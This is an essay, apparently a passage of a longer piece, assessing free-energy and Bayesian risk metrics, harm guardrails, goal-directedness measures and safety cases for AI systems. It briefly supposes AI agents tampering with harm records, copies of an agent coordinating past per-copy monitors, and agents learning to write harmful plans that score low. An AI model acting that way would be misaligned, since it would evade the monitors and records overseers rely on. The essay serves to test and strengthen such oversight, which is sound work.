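All three explanations predict the same actions, so the ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast them. It matters when developers improve a system's planning without changing its goals. An operator with the first goal would then prevent more accidents, while one with the second would start causing them. A preference distribution fitted to an AI system's behaviour has the same weakness as a fitted utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers must make assumptions about goals or planning that they cannot derive from behaviour.

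### The complete class theorem

Free-energy researchers sometimes appeal to another result from decision theory, the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The theorem shows that, under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is either the best rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) describes the theorem as a link between admissible models in frequentist statistics and priors in Bayesian statistics.

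The plant has four simple rules. As before, stopping loses 10 units, an accident loses 50, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a hazard and 0.2 if there isn't.

| Rule | Expected loss with a hazard | Expected loss without one | Prior hazard probability that makes it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 50 | 0 | Below 5% |
| Stop if the alarm sounds | 14 | 2 | 5% to 67% |
| Always stop | 10 | 10 | Above 67% |
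| Stop only if the alarm is silent | 46 | 8 | None |

The first three rules are admissible, and each is best for some prior. Stopping only when the alarm is silent is worse than stopping only when it sounds, whether or not there is a hazard, so it is not best for any prior.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), a paper on the free energy principle, states a broader version of the theorem, in which every pair of behaviours and preferences has some prior that makes the behaviour Bayes-optimal. The last row of the table is a counterexample as long as the alarm's error rates are fixed. If "prior" also covers beliefs about how the alarm works, an operator who thinks it is wired backwards has a good reason to stop when it is silent. Even then, the broader version fails for some behaviour. If smashing the control panel loses 60 units with or without a hazard, no belief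 about the plant makes that the best choice.

The paper then applies the theorem to the free energy principle, and adds that nobody can answer whether the Bayesian description fits a system's internal dynamics, because the internal states are inaccessible "by construction". But developers of an AI system can record its internal states directly, so they can at least investigate the question.

Wald's theorem also does not determine which prior to use. If an operator's prior probability of a hazard is 3% instead of 10%, an alarm raises it to 12% instead of 33%, and the operator keeps the plant running. An operator with either prior can be perfectly Bayesian. If hazards occur on one day in ten, the 3% prior is wrong, but only plant records can show that.

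### A forecast that 30 crashes refute

What makes a particular metric testable is a set of numbers that its designers fix in advance. Suppose a developer's model predicts that a car will crash in 1% of runs, and that the runs are independent. In 1,000 runs it predicts 10 crashes on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

If the cars crash 30 times, the count is more than six standard deviations above the model's prediction. Under the model, the probability of 30 or more crashes is about one in five million, so the model is wrong.

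The developer still has to find out which part of the model is wrong. Suppose each software fault crashes ten cars together. Then 30 crashes amount to three faults where the model predicted one, and three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The 1% rate might still be right, but the model would be wrong to treat the crashes as independent.

Some Bayesian models predict too little to be tested this way. If a developer starts out treating every crash rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the model gives every crash count from 0 to 1,000 the same probability, 1 in 1,001, so no count could contradict it. This prior is a fair starting point for learning the crash rate, but the developer can't claim afterwards to have predicted it.

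A free-energy metric can fail in the same way. If its designers predict a 1% crash rate for cars below a certain score, 30 crashes in 1,000 independent runs refute that prediction.

Losses need a different check, because counting crashes doesn't show how bad a crash is. If the designers state losses in money or injuries, someone can compare them with insurance claims or hospital records. If the losses express what stakeholders care about, the designers can test them by predicting a choice that the stakeholders haven't yet made, as with the new gamble above.

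### Bounds on the probability of harm

Plain Bayesian methods have produced several tools for AI risk. One of the more developed is a guardrail that rejects an AI agent's proposed action if the action might be too harmful. This is hard to judge because several theories of the world may fit the data but disagree about the harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of the theories is right, but that we don't know which. The highest estimate of harm from any of the theories would then be a safe upper limit, but it could come from a theory that is barely credible, so the guardrail ignores theories that the data have made very improbable.

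It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. Its estimate of the risk is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. Here is an invented committee of four:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Fraction of the running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
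| 2 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.08 | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.02 | 40% |

With α at 0.05, the guardrail drops theory 4 and estimates the risk at 2%. Lowering α to 0.01 keeps theory 4 and raises the estimate to 40%. The ordinary Bayesian average is 1.2%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true harm probability never exceeds the estimate. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. If the true theory had a prior of 10%, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.005, so the guardrail has to keep theory 4. This result doesn't require independent observations. A second result, for independent observations, is that a single cautious theory eventually gives a safe upper limit, but nobody can tell from the theorem how much data this takes.

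The experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated row of ten slot machines. An agent tries to win as much as it can in up to 25 plays, but a payout above a certain level counts as an explosion and ends the episode, so reward and safety conflict by design. The agent knows ten yes-or-no features of each machine and has to learn which ones raise the payout. There are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start.

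Over 10,000 episodes, a low α made the guardrail reject almost every action, which prevented explosions but also kept the agent from collecting most of the winnings. A high α let the agent explode often. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The guardrail that used only the average allowed no explosions when the rejection threshold was strict.

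The bound comes with a guarantee, but in this test it brought no clear gain over expected harm. The threshold mattered at least as much. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory failed often when it allowed any action with up to a 10% risk, because 25 actions in a row at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

The experiment also made the hardest assumption true. The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, and a computer could check them all.

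Bengio and colleagues raise the subtler problem that one theory may predict when harm occurs while another predicts when the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. The guardrail can keep both theories and treat tampering with the records as a harm in itself, which might stop an agent's first attempt to tamper.

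### A predictor that should have no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper by the same group, proposes a predictor for such a guardrail, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. Its forecasts average over all plausible explanations. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the forecast still includes the risk of harm, whereas a system that picked one explanation might miss it.

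*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training could accidentally produce a predictor that steers people towards harm. In the paper's design, the training data record most text as "someone claimed this" instead of as fact, and training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A separate guardrail withholds answers that would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

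Their main theorem sorts predictors into bands with a similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 100, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones. The 2026 paper acknowledges that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, and that the theorem is simple algebra once one assumes the limit C. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, titled its 2026 announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

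The safety argument therefore depends on reasons to think that R and C are small. In one example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users, but only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. The errors might not be independent, because one shared flaw, such as a blind spot for flattery, could cause thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues reply that widespread errors usually raise the training loss and so move a predictor into another band. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish what share of that band is dangerous.

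Unlike the theorem, a claim that R is small can be wrong, and the paper describes how to refute it. Researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones within a narrow band of training loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, since the search might have missed them.

The theorem also covers the guardrail only if its small permitted risks do not add up to a large one. Suppose each answer is allowed to raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the increases add. Then 1,000 answers could raise the harm's probability from one in 10,000 to 69%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to check or assume that this doesn't happen, for example by setting a total risk budget.

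### Measuring goal-directedness

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into three parts: what a system can affect, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. They want to limit the first two and keep the third. Checking how far a system pursues goals requires a way to measure it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary utility theory. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. The hypothetical agent can be imperfect, since its actions follow a Boltzmann distribution and the evaluator sets β to the level of competence that fits best.

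In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Random guessing has an average log probability of −0.69 and the best-fitting model has −0.50, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ambiguity, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign when the agent does worse than chance.

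They fix the relevant outcomes first and leave out the agent's own actions, to avoid rewarding an agent for whatever it does. The score still depends on which outcomes the evaluator lists. If a mouse is strongly directed towards cheese but shows no sign of seeking warmth, and the evaluator lists only warmth, the score will be misleadingly low. If the list includes the agent's actions, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score. For this reason, they say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful.

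They tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a windy 4 × 10 grid beside a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as its moves became more random. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for reaching it also fell, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. These tests show that the measure gives sensible results in a small world where the researchers can run any policy. Computing it for a large system may be infeasible.

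A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

For example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights range from 5 to 10 cm. Two random blocks give 15 cm on average. If the model can measure blocks well enough to reach 17.2 cm but reaches only 16.1 cm, it has achieved 1.1 cm of a possible 2.2 cm gain over random choice, so its score is 0.5. A score clearly above 1 would show that the evaluators had underestimated the model's ability, so errors of this kind can be detected from the results.

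Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times at each block count (3, 4 and 5). They estimated ability from subtasks, such as measuring one block with a noisy ruler. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

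The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as giving short answers.

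*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such side goals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, but three quarters of those went towards the key. When two paths were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

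A utility function that mentions only the goal square would not predict this attraction. One that also gives the key some value would fit, and would predict detours in new grids, a prediction the researchers could check. They also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity and found that its moves broadly agreed with the map. Such evidence can help to distinguish a mistaken belief from an unexpected goal, which behaviour alone may not do.

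*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and criticises the definition by MacDermott and colleagues in particular. The objection is right about a score with no stated goal, outcomes or baseline. But once an evaluator states all three, others can repeat the measurement and get the same answer, even though someone had to choose what to measure. None of these experiments tested whether systems with higher scores cause more harm, which is a more serious gap for safety.

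### Wrong models, missing hazards and the cost of computing

A Bayesian forecast can become very confident and still be wrong if every theory under consideration is false. Suppose a plant has hazards on 30% of winter days and on no other days, but its operator considers only two theories, a constant rate of 8% and a constant rate of 30%. The average daily rate is 7.5%, so after one typical year the evidence favours the 8% theory by more than 10^24 to one. The harm guardrail would discard the other theory. On a winter day it would put the risk at 8% and let the plant run, although the true risk is 30% and the operator should stop at 20%.

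The guardrail theorem is still correct, because it assumes that the true theory is on the list. A simple count of hazards on winter days can expose the failure, but someone has to think of counting those days separately. The 8% theory predicts about 7 hazards in 90 winter days, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the plant has about 27.

Unknown hazards are harder to assess, because there may be no cases to count yet. The 2026 paper on the Scientist AI has the same limit, since its measure of danger is what a perfect Bayesian would conclude from the available data, and it leaves open whether those data reveal the relevant hazards. Testing helps, but a thousand independent runs without an accident are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident in up to 0.3% of runs, and that bound applies only under the test conditions.

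Computing the exact posterior also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The slot-machine agent had ten features and 1,024 theories to check. With 100 features it would have about 10^30, so developers would have to train a neural network to approximate the posterior or check only a sample of theories. The proof of the harm bound applies to the exact posterior, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. Developers could use variational free energy to approximate the posterior and still use plain expected harm as the guardrail's score.

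## Deciding whether a unifying theory belongs in a safety argument

A theorem does not need to be falsifiable, so critics and defenders of the free energy principle have also argued about whether it is useful.

### The thermostat quiz

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, judges the principle by whether it is useful. He accepts that Noether's theorem is just as unfalsifiable, but points out that it keeps coming up in physicists' work. Anyone who tries to prove from scratch that a molecule drifting alone in space keeps its angular momentum will end up writing something very like the theorem's proof. Byrnes has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

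His main example is a thermostat connected to a heater. An engineer would call this a feedback control system. In the language of active inference, the system "predicts" a steady temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens in four cases:

- The thermostat's switch sticks a little.
- The heater has two thermostats and runs only when both call for heat.
- The heater has two thermostats and runs when either calls for heat.
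- The heater can turn on only once an hour.

Thinking about feedback gives the answers quickly. A sticky switch acts late in both directions, so the temperature swings over a wider range. If the two thermostats are set to 19°C and 21°C, the room stays near 19°C when both must signal for heat before the heater runs, and near 21°C when either one is enough. If the heater can turn on only once an hour, the room gets cold before the heater can restart. Byrnes bets that people who think of the system as making predictions would find the quiz very hard. He is probably right, because the two thermostats "predict" different temperatures, and the wiring determines which prediction comes true.

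Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, independently of each other. If either monitor can stop the system, 1% of dangerous actions get through. If both have to agree to stop it, 19% do. These figures come from the error rates and the rule for combining the monitors' decisions, and describing the monitors as minimising surprise wouldn't improve the calculation.

Byrnes also suggests quickly checking any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by looking for a very simple system that maintains itself without behaving that way. For example, someone might claim that the principle makes AI systems accept correction. A thermostat with its dial glued in place is a counterexample, because it keeps the temperature steady but can't be adjusted.

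### Wanting and expecting

Byrnes also objects that active inference merges wanting with expecting. People can do one without the other. For example, an operator who hears the alarm may well expect an accident without wanting one.

He adds that forecasting and acting are different learning problems. The outcome shows what a failed forecast should have been, but it doesn't show which other action would have worked when an action fails, so the two problems need at least partly different algorithms.

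The objection about wanting counts against Roman Leventov's remark, in *a reply to byrnes on the free energy principle*, that "Goals are just beliefs about the future." It counts less against the formula for expected free energy, which represents forecasts and preferences as separate distributions.

Software may fail to keep an agent's forecasts separate from its preferences. De Vries puts the forecasting model and the preference model inside one larger distribution, with parameters that the agent learns from experience. Suppose a plant starts having accidents on 10% of days, and the software raises the preference probability of an accident from 1% to 10% to match. The loss for each accident then falls from 4.6 to 2.3 nats, even though accidents have become more common. An evaluator should check that new accident data can change the forecasts but not the preferences.

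### Two defences of the principle

Leventov replies that control theory suits systems that engineers design, but gives an incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. Nobody knows whether the first AI with general human-level abilities will be a reinforcement learning agent, a descendant of today's language models or a swarm of smaller systems, so he argues that safety researchers need a framework that applies to all of these. He also thinks researchers should study perception and action both separately and as one coupled system.

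He is right that testing each part of a system doesn't replace testing the whole. A common vocabulary for goals and beliefs would also help people compare different kinds of AI. But expected loss is just as general, because an evaluator can calculate it for any system from the probabilities of its outcomes and the losses they cause.

Leventov also concedes that much of the literature "papers over" the step from the free energy principle, which concerns beliefs about the present, to active inference, which concerns choosing actions by their expected results. He therefore treats active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. If he is right, a developer cannot cite the principle as proof that expected free energy is the correct score.

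Leventov even calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, because most thinking systems cannot fit all their beliefs into one coherent set of probabilities. Bayesian decision theory makes the same assumption, so it would have the same problem. He still expects active inference to remain useful, as Newtonian mechanics has. But engineers trust Newtonian mechanics because measurements have shown where it works, and a free-energy risk score needs similar measurements.

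Jeff Beck defends the principle differently in the discussion below Byrnes's post. He sees it as part of a search for an exact definition of an agent. Mathematicians once assumed that every property defines a set. Russell's paradox showed that this leads to a contradiction, since the set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it did not. Beck thinks our everyday ideas of agents and beliefs may hide similar contradictions, which only a formal definition would reveal. He would define an agent by the statistics of what crosses its boundary.

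This is a good reason to do the research, and a definition does not need to be falsifiable. Byrnes says he would be interested in a definition that counted him as an agent but not a rock or a flame. He also says that someone who understands a robot's algorithm well enough can predict what it will do without settling what it "believes". Such predictions are enough for many safety questions, although nobody yet understands large neural networks that well.

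Beck also suggests making AI safer by recording what people do in some field and what results, and training an agent to reproduce both. Developers would then shift the outcomes slightly towards better ones while keeping the agent's actions typical of people, so that an instruction to end hunger would not lead to drastic measures. Byrnes replies that many human actions, such as deciding what to think about, leave no visible record, and that inventions by definition fall outside the data. Researchers could test Beck's proposal without deciding whether everything that persists minimises free energy.

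### What unification offers

A single formalism can make an assessor's work easier. De Vries describes software that represents a model as a network of small parts. Each part sends its neighbours a summary of what it implies about the variables they share. Perception, learning and planning all use the same kind of message, so engineers can write and test the inference code once. The most mature open-source package for this is RxInfer, which de Vries helped create.

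In the version de Vries recommends, each part updates on its own when new data arrive, so the effects of a failed sensor can stay local. A robot can also cope with a shortage of power. In his example of a robot football team, a player with less power available would make rougher estimates but keep playing.

The assumptions also become easier to find, because a generative model can list the hidden states, sensor error rates and preferences in one place.

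De Vries acknowledges that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated". Researchers have shown most of the advantages only in small experiments, and RxInfer still lacks the robustness, documentation and support that engineers expect from production tools.

Designers can also use the formula to notice things they have left out. They can use the information-gain term to ask whether anyone will act on what a plan reveals, and the ambiguity term to ask how reliable each sensor is in each state. De Vries gives the example of deciding whether a model of a ball in flight should include the wind. Often the right response to such a question is to improve the simulator without changing the score.

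### What unification can hide

Shared notation can make people wrongly believe they agree on what they are measuring. Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In active inference, "risk" means the divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones. Walters and colleagues use the word for a third quantity.

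Suppose an accident has a loss of 50, the preference distribution gives accidents a probability of 1%, and a perfect sensor reports whether one happens. For a single step, the different meanings give these results:

| Meaning of "risk" | Plan with no accidents | Plan with a 1% chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability times loss | 0 | 0.5 |
| Divergence from preferred outcomes | 0.010 | 0 |
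| Walters and colleagues, minus sign | 0.010 | 0 |
| Walters and colleagues, plus sign | 0.010 | 0.112 |

Two of the four give the accident-free plan the higher risk. If a developer reports choosing the plan with the lowest risk, nobody can tell whether that plan was safer.

Words such as "energy" and comparisons with physics can also make a score seem better supported than it is. De Vries describes two ways to derive the principle, one from physics and one from probability theory. In 2025, Beck and Maxwell Ramstead used the second to derive the core result from a rule of inference and the assumption of a Markov blanket, without Friston's physical assumptions. If the result does not need those assumptions, the success of physics is not evidence for it. Neither derivation shows that a free-energy score predicts accidents.

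A unified theory can also make a designer's choices look like consequences of the mathematics. De Vries writes that the cost function in active inference is not "hand-designed for each problem", and lists avoiding a separate layer of reward design as an advantage. But he also says that, for most of the paper, he assumes an engineer specifies the preference model, so the engineer still has to decide how bad an accident is.

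Finally, one mistake can affect every metric that uses the same model. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, all three miss one dangerous plan in 1,000. But if they share a world model and 5% of dangerous plans involve a hazard that the model leaves out, all three miss at least 50 in 1,000. An assessor who sees three low scores should therefore ask how much the monitors have in common.

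### Making a verbal claim testable

Psychologists have a similar problem with predictive processing, a family of theories that includes active inference. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, describes two explanations of anxiety: that anxious people hold beliefs about bodily threats too firmly to revise them, and that their brains give too little weight to signals from the body. If anxious people do worse at sensing their own heartbeat, supporters of either explanation could claim the result as evidence.

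Samara proposes that researchers commit to five things in advance. The list is meant for psychology, but it also works for Wen's claim that minimising surprise makes AI agents cautious:

| Commitment | One way to fill it in for Wen's claim |
|---|---|
| What the theory predicts, and over what period | Whether an agent takes an option with a small chance of a very large loss during one task |
| How to measure error, and which way it should change | Surprise under the preference distribution, which should be lower when the agent is cautious |
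| Which uncertainty matters, and how to vary it | Uncertainty about the chance of the loss, which researchers vary by giving the agent more or less data |
| How the agent reduces the error | By choosing other actions, with its preferences fixed |
| A prediction that a rival explanation does not share | The agent avoids the option more often than one that minimises expected loss with the same forecasts and losses |

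Samara gives the last commitment the most weight. It exposes a problem in this case, because the reward for information can lead to the opposite behaviour by making the dangerous option more attractive.

Samara also warns that researchers can invoke "precision", the weight a signal or belief receives, to explain any result after the fact. Designers of a risk metric could misuse β in the same way by adjusting it after each failure. Stating the five commitments does not guarantee a strong test, and doing so should be mostly redundant in a study that compares fully specified models.

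### Where a theory fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment later adopted it. Feakins and colleagues stress that developers should build the case from the start of development until they retire the system. Otherwise the case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

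They also criticise a published AI example that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Using a free-energy score below a threshold as evidence of safety leaves the same gap unless someone explains why a low score means little harm.

The framework in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) helps show where a theory belongs. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its parts. Claims state what is true of the system, evidence supports them, and arguments connect the two. Side claims give the conditions under which an argument works, and defeaters are reasons it might fail. Theories are reusable pieces of reasoning that engineers keep separate from any particular case.

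Suppose an AI agent proposes maintenance plans for the plant, and any plan that scores below 2 on a risk metric goes ahead without human approval. The main claim is that these plans pose an acceptable risk. It needs at least four supporting claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software calculates the documented score | An outside team recalculates a sample from the formula and the inputs | A wrong sign, or a β that the code applies twice |
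| At most one in 1,000 plans below 2 causes a serious accident | No accidents in 3,000 independent simulated plans that the designers had not used to set the threshold | Accidents in further tests, or one fault that affects many plans at once |
| The simulated plans resemble real ones | A comparison with plant records | New equipment, or an agent that has learned to write harmful plans with low scores |
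| The risk is acceptable | A decision by a named person who knows how bad the accidents could be and how many plans the agent will carry out | More plans or worse accidents than that person assumed |

The 3,000 simulated plans are just enough to support the second claim with 95% confidence. But if the agent carries out ten plans a day, one accident per 1,000 plans would mean one every 100 days. The plant's owner would surely want a lower rate. One accident per 100,000 plans would mean one every 27 years, and showing that rate by testing alone would take about 300,000 simulated plans without an accident.

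A good theory can reduce the need for testing by ruling out some accidents. If the plant has a relief valve, physics can put an upper limit on the pressure whatever the agent does. Inspectors can check the side claims that the valve is large enough and unblocked. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests.

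The free energy principle cannot support a safety claim, because a deadly system can satisfy its conditions as well as a safe one. The safety case can mention the principle in a note on how the designers came up with the metric's formula, as long as no safety claim depends on it. A tested process theory could support a safety claim. For example, if experiments had shown that agents of a certain kind reliably look behind an obstacle before driving past it, that result could support a claim about similar agents in similar traffic.

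### Looking for defeaters

An assessor who finds a defeater does not have to reject the whole case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a defeater to the claim "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". Developers have to answer the defeater, change the system or the case to address it, or state it as a remaining doubt. Somebody then has to decide whether a remaining doubt is small enough to accept. People who use Assurance 2.0 have to set such thresholds themselves, as do people who use free-energy theory.

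Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest questions that help assessors find defeaters. One is whether any term has different specialised meanings in different fields, which would help assessors spot the problem with "risk". Another is whether a case makes sense only because its authors drew the system's boundary too narrowly. Assessors who asked this would notice if a monitor scored each copy of an AI agent separately and so missed a plan that several copies shared.

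They also ask whether the safety argument explains away anomalies too easily. Suppose developers describe an agent as cautious, it causes an accident, and they reply that it must have preferred accidents all along. Their reply makes the theory fit the accident, but it contradicts the claim that the agent was safe.

Barrett and colleagues accept that every safety case contains simplifications that are not strictly true. Whoever writes the case needs to show that each one is "true enough" for the decision. The assumption that a sandbox is sealed may be true enough for a one-hour test if engineers have looked for leaks and found none, but it may not be true enough for an agent that has six months to find a leak.

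The decision-maker should also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A regulator can approve a metric without being able to follow the derivation of the free energy principle, provided the argument does not use that derivation, but should not approve it without knowing whether the score rewards or penalises information. Barrett and colleagues tried this method on a fictional robotics company, and it led them to change the system and the safety case. They have not yet tested whether it reveals how well real decision-makers understand a case.

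### Whether the score measures harm

The second claim in the plant's safety case is about validity, which is how well a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what their designers intended. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work arguing that broader claims need stronger evidence. A score that predicts crashes on a simulated highway therefore needs much more support to show that AI agents in general are safe.

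Safety scores often leave out how common or how serious a problem is, so halving a score does not necessarily halve the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels.

One paper's proposed metric multiplies a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. One model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about 7 times higher for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also far more common. By the formula, an unrefused request for sexual content was about 800 times more frequent than one about self-harm. (The paper's table lists 0.0012 for sexual content, but its formula gives 0.0090, which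 is a good reason to have someone recalculate a published score.) The result measures only frequency, so an evaluator would have to add severity to get risk.

Simple baselines can expose a bad metric. The R-Judge benchmark asks models to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 on the benchmark's headline measure. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. A free-energy monitor should likewise be compared with one that always raises the alarm, and the scoring should penalise false alarms.

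A test also needs enough systems. When Wang and colleagues had results for seven models, two safety measures appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. If a developer reports that a free-energy score tracks danger across seven AI systems, that relationship might also be due to chance.

Even a narrow safety score may combine several things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined models' tendency to decline harmful requests and found that several separate dimensions predicted the models' held-out responses far better than one did. Designers who combine crashes, delays and information gain in one number should also report each one separately.

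### A checklist for a proposed metric

An evaluator can answer the first questions below by reading. A metric that fails them may not be worth an expensive test.

1. **What could refute it?** The designers should name a result that would make them withdraw the claim that low scores mean little harm. If no result would, nobody should use the metric for safety decisions. If the claim is testable and only the theory behind it is not, the metric can go forward without the theory as support.

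2. **What does it reduce to?** The designers should write out the formula, including the sign of every term and the value of β, in terms of known quantities. If they can't, the metric should not be used, since nobody can check it. If it turns out to be expected loss, the free-energy justification adds nothing, but the metric may still be good, and the designers should call it expected loss.

3. **Which decisions does it change?** An evaluator should run the metric and a plain expected-loss score on the same plans and examine every disagreement. If they never disagree, the simpler score is enough. If the metric approves dangerous plans because they would produce information that nobody will use, that should bar it until the designers remove the term.

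4. **Does it beat the simpler metric on held-out incidents?** These are incidents that the designers did not use to build or adjust either metric, and both metrics should raise the same number of false alarms. Suppose the new metric catches 33 of 40 incidents and the simpler one catches 30. If the new one caught six that the simpler one missed, and missed three that it caught, the difference could easily be luck. A coin tossed nine times gives a split at least that uneven about half the time. A tie removes the claim that the theory improves prediction, but does not bar the metric. A clearly worse result does bar it, and so does missing too many incidents for the intended use, even if the simpler metric misses more. Without any such test, the metric should stay in research.

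5. **Who set the preferences and the threshold?** The safety case should name the people who decided how bad each outcome is and how much risk to accept, and give their reasons. If the designers say that these numbers follow from the theory, that justification fails, but the numbers may still be reasonable and somebody with the authority to accept the risk can adopt them. If nobody will take responsibility for them, the metric should not decide when an AI system may act without human approval.
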